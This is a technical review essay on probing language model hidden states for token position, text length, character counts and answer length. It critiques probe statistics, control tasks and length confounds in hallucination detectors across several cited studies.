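Repeating the split many times doesn't make up for a small sample. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used probes on the last prompt token to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small decoder, would solve a programming task. The AUC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008 over 50 random splits. All 50 splits draw on the same 444 tasks, of which the model solved 178. For that AUC and those task counts, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.018, or an interval of about ±0.035, which is four times as wide.

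Choosing the best of 36 layers by score also introduces bias, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Di Cicco avoids this by choosing the layer within each training set. Among the last eight layers, layer 30 scored highest in 16 of the 50 splits and layer 29 in 13. The cross-validated AUCs of these eight layers all lie between 0.873 and 0.878, with a slight decline after layer 30. Di Cicco takes the decline as a sign that the final layers turn to predicting the next token, but such small differences are weak evidence for a trend, even though the layers share the same tasks and part of the sampling error therefore cancels when they are compared.

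When examples of one class are scarce, adding more of the other can still improve a probe. In spam detection with one to ten positive examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim gained 0.045 AUC on average by training on every available negative example instead of an equal number. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain disappeared.

### Checks on a good score

The most obvious alternative explanation for a high AUC is that the probe detects content rather than length. If the long texts are news articles and the short ones are chat messages, a probe can score well by recognising the genre. Cutting the same articles to two lengths removes this difference. Both versions should end with a complete sentence, since a text that breaks off mid-sentence would give the probe a new cue. Adding the same closing question to every text makes the endings identical.

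To test the procedure, the researcher assigns the labels "long" and "short" at random and repeats every step, including the choice of layer and penalty. Over many shuffles, the held-out AUC should average 0.5. A higher average suggests a leak, such as choosing the layer by its held-out score. Shuffling can't detect a difference in genre between the long and short texts, because random labels are unrelated to both genre and length.

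In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a stricter test, the control task, to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

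Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to this design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In real text, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best model for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag, and they argue that such a task may be relatively trivial and unlike natural language. The design also needs adapting for length, which has one label per text instead of one per word. A length study could randomly label each topic "long" or "short", train a probe on those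 labels, and test it on new texts about the same topics. The score would show how well a probe can do by recognising topics.

Two further baselines show where a length signal comes from. One is the same probe on a model with random weights. Since even an untrained decoder has a positional signal, only the difference between the two scores is a product of training. The other is a classifier that works from the text alone. It must not see the whole text, or it could simply count the words and score 1.0. A fair version uses only the last 20 tokens, or the proportions of different words. If it matches the probe, wording could explain the probe's score. (For the length of an answer that the model has yet to write, the surface features of the prompt make a similar baseline.)

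The simplest check is to test the probe at layer 0, before any attention. In a RoPE model whose prompts all end in the same token, the last token's input vector is identical for every prompt, so the probe gives every text the same score. Every pair of texts is then a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC must be 0.5.

A different result at layer 0 usually means a mistake in the code. When a model processes texts of different lengths together, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right and the program takes the last column, it picks up a padding token for short texts and a real token for long ones, so the AUC at layer 0 is 1.0. Another common mistake is reading the first layer's output instead of the input vectors.

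A score below 0.5 can arise without a mistake in the hidden states. If one fold has more short texts than the others, a probe trained on the other folds is biased towards "long" and gives that fold a higher constant output. Pooling the outputs of all folds then ranks short texts above long ones. Folds with equal numbers of long and short texts prevent this.

The check doesn't apply to prompts that end in different tokens, or to BERT or GPT-2, whose added position vectors make position readable at layer 0.

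### Why an easy task hides a loss of precision

Many experiments compare texts of very different lengths, which makes it easy to detect a length signal but hard to measure how precise it is. If the hidden states encode length along a single direction with normally distributed noise, the AUC for two fixed lengths is Φ(gap/(noise × √2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the difference in length in tokens, and the noise is a standard deviation in tokens. The table compares a precise layer with one whose noise is five times as large.

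| Noise | AUC, 50 against 500 tokens | AUC, 250 against 300 tokens | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.000 | 0.96 | 16 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 0.999 | 0.64 | 80 tokens |

On the easy task, the loss of precision lowers AUC by only 0.001, far less than the sampling error of any realistic test set. AUC can therefore stay near 1.0 across all layers even if precision declines greatly in the late ones. Testing several length gaps, including narrow ones, or fitting a regression would reveal the decline.

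In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024), Ju and colleagues also found accuracy too high to distinguish layers. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 to tell true from false supporting texts, and layers with visibly different hidden states had similarly high accuracy. So they measured usable information instead, which is the average gain in log probability over a guess that ignores the hidden state. With two equally common classes, the maximum is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns probability 0.6 to the right answer has perfect accuracy but only 0.26 bits of usable information, while one that always assigns 0.99 has 0.99 bits.

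This score depends on how confident the probe is, so changing the penalty changes the score even if the ranking of the texts stays the same. The score can also be negative. Ju and colleagues measured averages as low as −0.56 bits in the middle layers of Llama 2 70B. The information in a hidden state can't be negative, so these values mean that the probe was often confidently wrong on held-out texts.

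### When other probes read length by accident

Length can also confound probes that target something else. If false statements in a data set run longer than true ones, a probe for truth may partly detect length. Ju and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their supporting texts varied, so the question that followed began at different positions. To test whether this mattered, they gave every text the same content label, added zero to three newlines before the question, and trained probes to tell the four groups apart. The usable information stayed close to what random guessing would give, especially in the higher layers, and they concluded that positional encoding was irrelevant noise.

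The test is too weak for that conclusion. It shifts the question by at most three tokens, and the paragraphs before the question already vary in length. At position 200, three extra tokens lower the 1/n signal from 0.0050 to 0.0049. A probe that misses such a shift might still detect a difference of 100 tokens between two classes of text.

Scores from detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, can correlate strongly with answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several detectors with a length baseline on three sets of factual questions. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUC of 0.721 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.713 for Mistral 7B. Eigenscore, a detector based on the models' internal representations, had AUCs of 0.747 and 0.694, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. Semantic entropy, which measures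 how much sampled answers differ in meaning, did better than length on both models, at 0.773 and 0.732. The correlations don't prove that Eigenscore measures only length, since an uncertain model might produce both longer and less consistent answers. But without the length baseline, readers could overestimate how much Eigenscore detects beyond length.

In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that describe chest X-rays, a logistic regression on response length alone scored 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the question type and the case category raised this only to 0.858. Raw length scored 0.782 across all models. A logistic regression on one number can't change the ranking except to reverse it, so the 0.843 and 0.782 presumably come from different subsets or ways of averaging. For narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length scored 0.449, about the same as guessing.

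Each detector needs its own test for dependence on length, because a label that depends on length doesn't always produce a detector that does. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a data set on which one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. The uncertainty measures tested there still showed no consistent dependence on length.

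One option is to remove length from the hidden states before training. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted success at programming with an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probe. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842.

The subtraction removes only the part of the signal that changes linearly with length, so over a wide range of lengths, most of a 1/n signal would remain available to the probe. This matters less here because Di Cicco also trained three non-linear models on prompt length alone, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.657. Length alone can't produce an AUC of 0.842 on these tasks, though it may still contribute.

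Scoring a detector separately on texts of similar length avoids assuming a linear relationship. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs by length into four equal-sized groups and reports AUCs between 0.955 and 0.980. The longest group still ranges from 174 to 854 characters, so length could affect the AUC within it. For the longest tenth of outputs, the AUC was 0.865, but with only 31 examples the uncertainty was ±0.080.

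A detector's score can also correlate with answer length because both depend on whether the answer is correct. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests this for a confidence score computed from the first token of an answer. On one set of questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. After removing the linear effect of correctness from both score and length, the correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On a second set, two of the models still had correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 after this correction, so length still had some influence there.

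Mehrafarin and Konstas used control labels to address the same problem with position. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once. Each state's label records whether that answer was correct. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by reading a state's position and predicting the success rate there. For the control, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks every other link between states and labels. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe scored 0.836 at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B and the control probe scored 0.552, so the success rate at each position explains little of the real probe's result.

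A second control assigned each position a random label, which stayed the same for every question. The average AUC was 0.615. A probe can score above 0.5 on this task only by using information about where in the reasoning a state comes from, whether that information is a positional signal or wording typical of that point. Because the labels follow no order, the task is hard for a linear probe even when position is easy to read, so the modest score doesn't imply a weak positional signal.

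## In which layers can position and length be read, and why does the signal fade?

In models that add a position vector to each token at the input, probes read position best in the first layers and worst in the last. Decoders without such vectors start with no position signal, develop one over a few layers and lose part of it towards the end. Encoders with RoPE contain little information about absolute position at any layer. Training to predict words causes much of the loss in late layers, at least in small encoders. But a probe's score can also fall because position, though still in the hidden state, has become harder to separate from the other information there.

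### Position in decoders

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares four 24-layer decoders, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The models trained on the same texts, 1,024 tokens at a time, and differed only in positional encoding. One learned a vector for each position, one used the original transformer's fixed sine and cosine waves, and one used ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The fourth had no positional encoding.

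Haviv and colleagues trained a probe on each layer's output to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. For the model without positional encoding, the probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but it could estimate position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as in the model with learned position vectors and seemed to do better than in the ALiBi model. All four models lost a significant amount of position information in the final layers.

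The probe was a two-layer network, so these profiles don't show what a linear probe would find. This matters most for the model without positional encoding, because part of its signal could be the change in spread that Chi and colleagues described, which a linear probe can't use until a feed-forward block has converted it. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single layer can recover position from the causal mask, so the slow start isn't a limit of the architecture. The probe was more accurate near the start of a text than near the end, as expected from a signal like 1/n that flattens.

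*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) reports position probes for newer attention designs. The decoders have 345 million parameters and 16 layers, and were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Three of them use sparse attention, in which each token attends to a local window of 512 tokens and to 32 short chunks that the model selects from the text. Of these three, one has no positional encoding, one uses T5's learned, distance-dependent terms, and one uses HoPE, a variant of RoPE that keeps only the faster rotations.

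These probes were also two-layer networks. For each layer, Hu and colleagues calculated the fraction by which the probe reduced the error compared with always guessing the same value, and then averaged over the 16 layers. The last column of the table converts the fraction into tokens.

| Positional encoding | Error removed after 10,000 training steps | After 30,000 steps | Average error left, in tokens |
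|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 47.5% | 1,059 |
| T5 | 33.4% | 36.7% | 1,276 |
| HoPE | 14.3% | 14.9% | 1,715 |

With ordinary full attention, position was again easier to read without positional encoding than with HoPE. This may be because HoPE already gives the model a measure of distance, so the model gains less from working out absolute position. As position information increased in the model without positional encoding, its accuracy at finding facts in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 42.0% to 1.0%. Hu and colleagues think the model had overfitted to the positions it saw in training.

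An average over layers reveals little about how the signal varies between them. A score of 47.5% could come from a moderate signal in every layer, or from an excellent signal in half of the layers and none in the rest. However, the team found that for the models with T5's position terms and with no position encoding, probes on intermediate layers kept low errors up to about 16,000 tokens, twice the training length.

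Some decoders may not develop an absolute position signal. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) study hybrids that alternate between layers where a token attends only to a window of recent tokens and layers without positional encoding where it attends to all the preceding text. They report that in 2025 Puvvada and colleagues could not predict absolute position from the hidden states of such hybrids, but could in decoders with full attention in every layer and no positional encoding.

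The analysis by Dawes and colleagues suggests why. It uses the same simplified case as Zuo and colleagues did, with equal attention and unrelated value vectors. In a layer with a window of w tokens, the attention outputs at two tokens d places apart have a cosine similarity of

1 − d/w

as long as d is smaller than w. For a window of 128 and a distance of 10, that is 0.92 anywhere in the text after the first window. With full attention, Zuo and colleagues' formula √(i/j) gives 0.95 for positions 90 and 100, and 0.995 for positions 990 and 1,000. The windowed layers therefore supply a measure of distance that works equally well everywhere but does not reveal where in the text the tokens are. The full-attention layers of a hybrid still have a causal mask, so these models could develop an absolute signal. If Puvvada and colleagues are right, they don't.

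Enouen and Galhotra's result on a hybrid model seems to contradict this, because their linear probe recovered an item's place in a list with 82.7% accuracy. But their lists had only 20 short items, so much of each list fits into the first window of 128 tokens, where the number of visible tokens still grows with position.

### Sentence length in BERT

BERT adds position vectors at the input, and its length signal declines steadily through most of the network. Mohebbi and colleagues trained their length probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000. They represented each sentence in two ways, as the average of its tokens' hidden states and as the hidden state of the marker that BERT places at the start of every text. The table gives the share of sentences whose length the probe predicted exactly after rounding. The second row is calculated from the differences they report between the two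 methods.

| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the tokens | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Start marker | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Accuracy at each layer depends considerably on which vector is probed. At layer 7, a probe on the average vector is still right for 70% of sentences, while a probe on the start marker is right for only 39%. A study that probed only the start marker would place the loss of the signal several layers earlier.

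It is unclear whether the target is a word count or a length bin. The paper describes it as the number of words, but the dataset labels length in six bins, and the paper doesn't explicitly say that raw counts replaced them. If the bins were kept, an exact answer means only the right bin, which is easier to predict than the number of words.

Mohebbi and colleagues also estimated how much each token contributes to the probe's prediction. They multiplied the token's hidden state by the gradient of the probe's output with respect to the averaged vector. In the higher layers, the main contributors were the full stop and the marker that BERT places at the end of a text. Two-dimensional plots of the hidden states were consistent with this. In the last layers, the end marker and the full stop still formed patterns by position, while *the* and *and* no longer did.

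It makes sense that these tokens keep the signal longest, because the position of the last token is the length of the text. But the contribution scores would look similar even if the end marker no longer encoded its position. Like the start marker in Llama and Mistral, a distinctive end marker contributes less to the average of a longer text, so a probe can read the length from that average. A component that grows in proportion to the marker's position would contribute the same amount at every length, 20/20 in a text of 20 tokens and 40/40 in a text of 40. The plots are better evidence that position survives in these tokens, although they don't measure how strong the pattern is.

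### Three positional encodings in the same encoder

The most useful linear profiles come from *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, which Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski published in May 2026. They trained three encoders from scratch to predict masked words, as BERT was trained to do, on the same set of about 22 billion tokens of English web text. The encoders share an architecture, with six layers and hidden states of 720 numbers, except that one adds a learned vector for each position, one uses RoPE, and one uses T5's distance terms.

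Lequeu and colleagues joined Wikipedia texts into 500 documents of 512 tokens and fitted a ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) to predict each token's position. They trained on 400 documents, tested on the other 100, and averaged the results over five runs. The first three rows of the table show R². The last row converts the scores for learned vectors into a typical error in tokens, calculated as 148 × √(1 − R²), where 148 is the root-mean-square error of always guessing the middle of a 512-token text.

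| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| T5's distance terms | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Typical error with learned vectors (tokens) | 15 | 15 | 26 | 49 | 63 | 129 |

With learned vectors, a linear probe can read position almost perfectly in the early layers, but its accuracy collapses in the last layer. Accuracy already declines between the second and fifth layers, where R² falls only from 0.99 to 0.82 but the typical error quadruples.

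For learned vectors in the last layer, the paper's table gives an R² of 0.24, but its text gives 0.34. Either value would be a sharp drop from the earlier layers. A second probe predicts the number of the sentence or line that a token belongs to, which is a closely related target. In the first five layers, this probe always scores 0.03 to 0.05 below the first. It scores 0.23 in the last layer, which fits 0.24 much better than 0.34, so the error is probably in the text.

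With the RoPE encoder, R² for a token's position in the document never exceeds 0.32, so a linear probe can estimate that position only roughly. A probe on the same hidden states can estimate fairly well how far along a token is within its sentence. R² for this relative position peaks at 0.73 with RoPE and 0.80 with learned vectors, then falls to 0.50 and 0.46 in the last layer. Nearby words and punctuation are enough to estimate progress through a sentence, and RoPE preserves the order of nearby words.

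### Why RoPE decoders differ from RoPE encoders

Some RoPE models do carry absolute position. Enouen and Galhotra's linear probe identified an item's place in a list with 94.8% accuracy halfway through a RoPE decoder. The obvious difference is the causal mask, which gives a decoder a source of absolute position that an encoder doesn't have. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders so that they could study positional encoding without the mask's contribution.

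Haviv and colleagues measured how much depends on the mask by training decoders and encoders with and without positional encoding. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Their largest decoder could make up for the missing position vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 without positional encoding and 13.05 with learned vectors. An encoder predicting masked words could not, and its perplexity was 147.18 without positional encoding and 4.06 with learned vectors.

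However, this explains only why RoPE decoders have absolute position, not how readable it is at each depth. Haviv and colleagues did not train a RoPE model, and Hu and colleagues trained some but did not report position probes for them. Enouen and Galhotra probed the residual stream at only one depth. Ruscio and colleagues report results by layer, but for attention scores. In Mistral, the share of leakage they attribute to position in the residual stream rises from about 50% in the first layer to 85–90% by layer 25 of 32. Llama and Qwen show no strong trend. The study's estimates of these shares conflict with each other, so they are weak evidence about where a probe would succeed.

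### The word-prediction head

An encoder that predicts masked words ends in a word-prediction head, a matrix that converts the last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Lequeu and colleagues suspected that this head caused the collapse in the last layer. Position is of little use for predicting a masked word, because being token 40 rather than token 400 rarely makes the word more likely to be *ferry* than *train*.

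To test this, they built a fourth encoder that keeps position separate from content. Each hidden state has 48 numbers for position and 720 for content. The two parts share attention weights but pass on separate values. The feed-forward block reads both parts together and writes to each. The word-prediction head reads only the 720 content numbers. A linear probe on this model's whole hidden state still had an R² of 0.92 at the fifth layer, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary encoder with learned vectors.

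They then trained a second version in which the head reads all 768 numbers. The two versions had similar scores up to the fifth layer. In the last layer, the positional part lost much of its signal only in the second version, whose head read it. The design, data and training were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the prediction task causes the collapse.

However, the comparison doesn't show that position would harm word prediction. When the head ignores the positional part of the last hidden state, no training signal reaches that part. Training therefore never adjusts what the last feed-forward block writes there, and the residual stream carries position through more or less by default. A head could learn to ignore a few positional directions. But it has to distinguish about 30,000 vocabulary entries with a few hundred numbers, and removing position may free some of those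 numbers to help distinguish words. This mechanism is a guess that the experiment did not test.

An older comparison, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, supports the same explanation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer architecture on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction. For translation, they examined the encoder, which passes its output to a separate decoder instead of predicting words directly. They collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words. For each occurrence, they found the five other occurrences of the same word with the most similar hidden states and measured how far their positions were from its own.

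Position became less important from layer to layer in all three models, especially in the two that predict words. In the translation encoder, the hidden states were still visibly ordered by position in the last layer. Voita and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which a model gradually replaces information about its input with information about its output. They measured only how much position shapes the similarity between hidden states, so a linear probe might still read position after it has stopped determining which states are closest.

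Translation encoders, which have no prediction head, also lose some precision, so a prediction head can't explain every decline. In *P-Transformer*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on six-layer translation encoders with fixed position vectors. When the model translated single sentences, accuracy was very high in the first three layers and then fell, reaching 62.2% in the last. Most of the misses were small, with 95.1% of predictions within three places of the true position.

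When the same architecture translated whole documents, the last layer's accuracy was only 0.5%. Its accuracy within three places was 1.4%, about the same as random guessing among 512 positions. But that model had failed to train properly on a small dataset of talks, and Li and colleagues note that a document model trained on a larger dataset does preserve position. Long inputs alone therefore don't erase it. They argue that the loss of position caused the failed training, and a modified model that adds position vectors to the queries and keys trained successfully.

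Chi and colleagues probed an untrained decoder with random weights and found that the error in predicting position decreased with depth, whereas Haviv and colleagues' trained decoder without positional encoding lost position in its final layers. The two experiments differ in size and data, but the contrast suggests that training, rather than depth itself, causes the late loss.

### How a signal can fade without disappearing

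A probe's score depends on how large the signal is compared with everything else that varies along the probe's direction. The AUC formula for normally distributed noise, Φ(gap/(noise × √2)), depends only on the ratio of gap to noise. Let Δ be the difference between the mean probe scores of long and short texts, and σ the standard deviation within each group. Their ratio is

d′ = Δ/σ

The formula then becomes

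AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 is there because AUC compares two random texts, and their variances add up.

In the next table, the length signal Δ stays constant and only the spread of other content along the probe's direction grows. The last column gives the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the two means, which is Φ(d′/2).

| Spread of other content | d′ | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 0.9999 | 99.7% |
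| Doubled | 2.7 | 0.97 | 91% |
| Tripled | 1.8 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Six times as large | 0.9 | 0.74 | 67% |

If the spread of the other content triples while the length signal stays the same, AUC falls from above 0.999 to 0.90. AUC would fall by the same amount if the spread stayed the same and the length signal shrank to a third, so a researcher could not distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

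We can expect the spread to grow because a model with added position vectors adds them to the residual stream once, and every later layer adds more content. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream tends to grow unless the layers' outputs systematically point against it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured the stream's variance after every layer of language models with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters and found such growth in standard designs. The ratios it reports for the larger size imply that the most common design ends with about 3.5 times the variance of a design that deliberately limits growth.

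If every number in the hidden state becomes ten times as large, Δ and σ both grow tenfold and d′ stays the same, so growth alone does not hurt a probe. To lower d′, the new content must also overlap with the directions that carry length. A probe can avoid some of this overlap, because it can use hundreds of directions and combine several weak signals. If the noise in different directions is independent, the squares of their d′ values add up, so nine directions with a d′ of 1.8 each would together restore the original 5.4. A falling score therefore suggests that the new content overlaps with most of the directions that carry length, or that the length signal itself has shrunk.

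The BERT results happen to match the tripled spread. If the probe's errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.29 units when the probe is exactly right for 91% of sentences, and about 0.86 units, almost three times as much, when it is exactly right for 44%. A unit is one word or one bin, depending on the labels. For two groups of sentences five units apart, d′ would fall from about 17 to 5.8, but AUC would stay above 0.9999 in both layers.

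The same reasoning shows how abrupt the collapse in Lequeu and colleagues' encoder is. If position enters the hidden state linearly, R²/(1 − R²) is the ratio of the variance due to position to that due to everything else. With learned vectors, this ratio falls from about 99 in the first layer to 4.6 in the fifth. If the position signal stayed constant, the standard deviation of the other content would have to grow by a factor of roughly 1.5 per layer, which gradual accumulation could plausibly explain. Between the fifth and sixth layers the ratio falls to 0.32, which would require that standard deviation to grow 3.8 times in a single layer, or the position signal to shrink to about a quarter of its size.

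A sudden change of this kind would require the last layer to rewrite much of the hidden state. Large decoders may do something similar. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer adds relative to the size of the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays small, except in the last few layers. The measurement covers all content, so it doesn't show what happens to position in those layers.

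Position can also move to new directions. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) tested models with added position vectors by removing those vectors from the hidden states at one layer at a time. The control removed random vectors of the same size. In a model with added vectors only, removing the position vectors consistently reduced accuracy more than the control did. In a model that also used RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer. The paper concludes that RoPE suppresses the positional directions, but the experiment tested only the original vectors. If later layers re-encoded position along other directions, a probe trained on those layers could still find it.

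### How far the rule holds

The drop in the last layers has broader support than the early peak. In the encoders and decoders that Haviv et al., Mohebbi et al. and Lequeu et al. probed, the last layers scored below the best layer regardless of positional encoding. An early peak requires added position vectors. Without them, the best layer for absolute position tends to come later. It was the third of six in the RoPE encoder and somewhere after the first few layers in Haviv et al.'s decoder without positional encoding.

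The loss varies too much between models to give a general estimate. BERT loses precision over many layers, while Lequeu and colleagues' encoder with learned vectors loses most of its remaining signal in a single layer. The largest of these models has 1.3 billion parameters, and none of the decoders uses RoPE, so applying the rule to current large decoders is an extrapolation.

Other measures of position can rise with depth. The drift that Huber and colleagues found between copies of the same text grows in later layers. In the hybrids that Dawes and colleagues trained, the tendency of nearby tokens to have similar hidden states strengthens over the layers and then weakens somewhat. Neither result shows that a linear probe would read absolute position better in later layers, since hidden states can drift apart in ways that don't follow the token count. The rule also applies only to the position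 and length of the input. Counts that a model uses to predict its next word or plan its answer can become easier to read with depth.

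## Do models encode counts and the length of their answers in the same way?

Models encode counts and answer length differently. The first two layers of a language model can count text the model has already received, whereas the length of an answer it has yet to write usually becomes readable around the middle of the network. Input position becomes harder to read in the last layers, but answer length often stays readable there. A probe that predicts answer length doesn't show that the model has planned its answer, because the type of question alone is a good predictor of the answer's length.

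### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a text breaks, a model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its tokens don't give it any of these directly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, computes them. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In one of their examples, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. Adding a space and *tin* would bring the line to 46, which fits, but adding a space and *aluminum* would bring it to 51.

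Unlike token position, character count restarts on every line and depends on how long the tokens are, so the model has to compute it. But a linear probe could already read it after layer 1 (the second layer, since Gurnee and colleagues number them from 0), with an R² of 0.985. If every line width accounts for the same amount of text, that R² means a typical error of about 4 characters, which is small but enough to misjudge whether a word fits.

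Attention heads in the first two layers count the characters in a line. Each head first attends to the last line break and, after a certain number of tokens, spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. The weight left on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has, much as the weight on the first token indicates position in the 1/n example. The head's output converts this into characters, at about four per token, and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different distances, so together they cover the whole line. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

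### The curve behind the linear fit

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a curve that twists through several dimensions, six of which capture 95% of the variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985 because the averages move steadily in one direction as the count increases, much as a person climbing a spiral staircase gets steadily higher while going round.

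They also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, with a typical error of 5 characters. Each probe responds to a range of neighbouring counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows, so the model's count is less precise on long lines.

The curve has two advantages over a straight line. If 150 counts lay on a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need very large vectors. A curve can separate neighbours while keeping all the vectors about the same size. It also lets an attention head compare two counts. Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Certain heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and they attend strongly to the last line break when the current line is nearly full. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the dot product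 would multiply them. A count of 42 would then give 2,100 with a width of 50 and 6,300 with a width of 150, so the score would be higher for the line that is far from full.

Several such heads, each with a different offset, give the number of characters remaining. Features that respond to this number appear about a third of the way through the network. At about 90% of its depth, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't, and it predicts with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a line break.

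Haiku uses the count to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that encode the count at one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count in the *aluminum* example with the average for a different count, Haiku changed its prediction about the line break. But probes alone did not lead them to this mechanism. Their first attempts made little progress, partly because they were probing for a mixture of token position and line width, and partly because they did not expect to find the line width only at the line breaks.

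### Predicting the length of an answer

Line breaking depends mostly on text that the model has already received, while the length of an answer depends on text that doesn't exist yet. Merzouk and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict answer length in Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. One predicts the length of the whole answer from the last token of the prompt. The other predicts the remaining length at each token of the answer. Both take the hidden states of all layers at once.

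The prompts come from five sets of real questions, including GSM8K's school maths problems, and two artificial tasks in which the model counts up to a number n or down from it. Merzouk and colleagues left out answers that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 0.5% of Llama's answers to GSM8K but about a third of its answers to OpenThoughts-1k, a set of problems that need long reasoning, so the results for that set describe only the shorter answers.

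The table shows how well different methods predict the length of Llama's GSM8K answers before the model has written anything.

| Method | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 |
| Regression on the prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 |
| Median length of nine other answers to the same question | 34.8 |

The regression uses only the text of the prompt and achieves half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. The last row shows roughly how well any method could do. The model samples its words at random, so its answers to the same question vary in length, and this variation can't be predicted from the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues estimate that this randomness causes an average error of between 30.0 and 34.8 tokens, so much of the probe's remaining error is unavoidable.

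The probe also beat a constant guess for every other model and set of questions. On the real questions, its error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's.

A natural baseline for the second probe is a countdown that starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for every token written. On Llama's GSM8K answers, the second probe missed by 36.6 tokens on average and the countdown by 44.0. Across the 20 combinations of model and data set, the second probe was clearly better in 13, about equal in two and worse in five. The hidden states in the middle of an answer usually add information to the initial estimate. Position alone can't explain the second probe's accuracy on Llama's GSM8K answers, since a countdown from the median length would miss by roughly 59 tokens.

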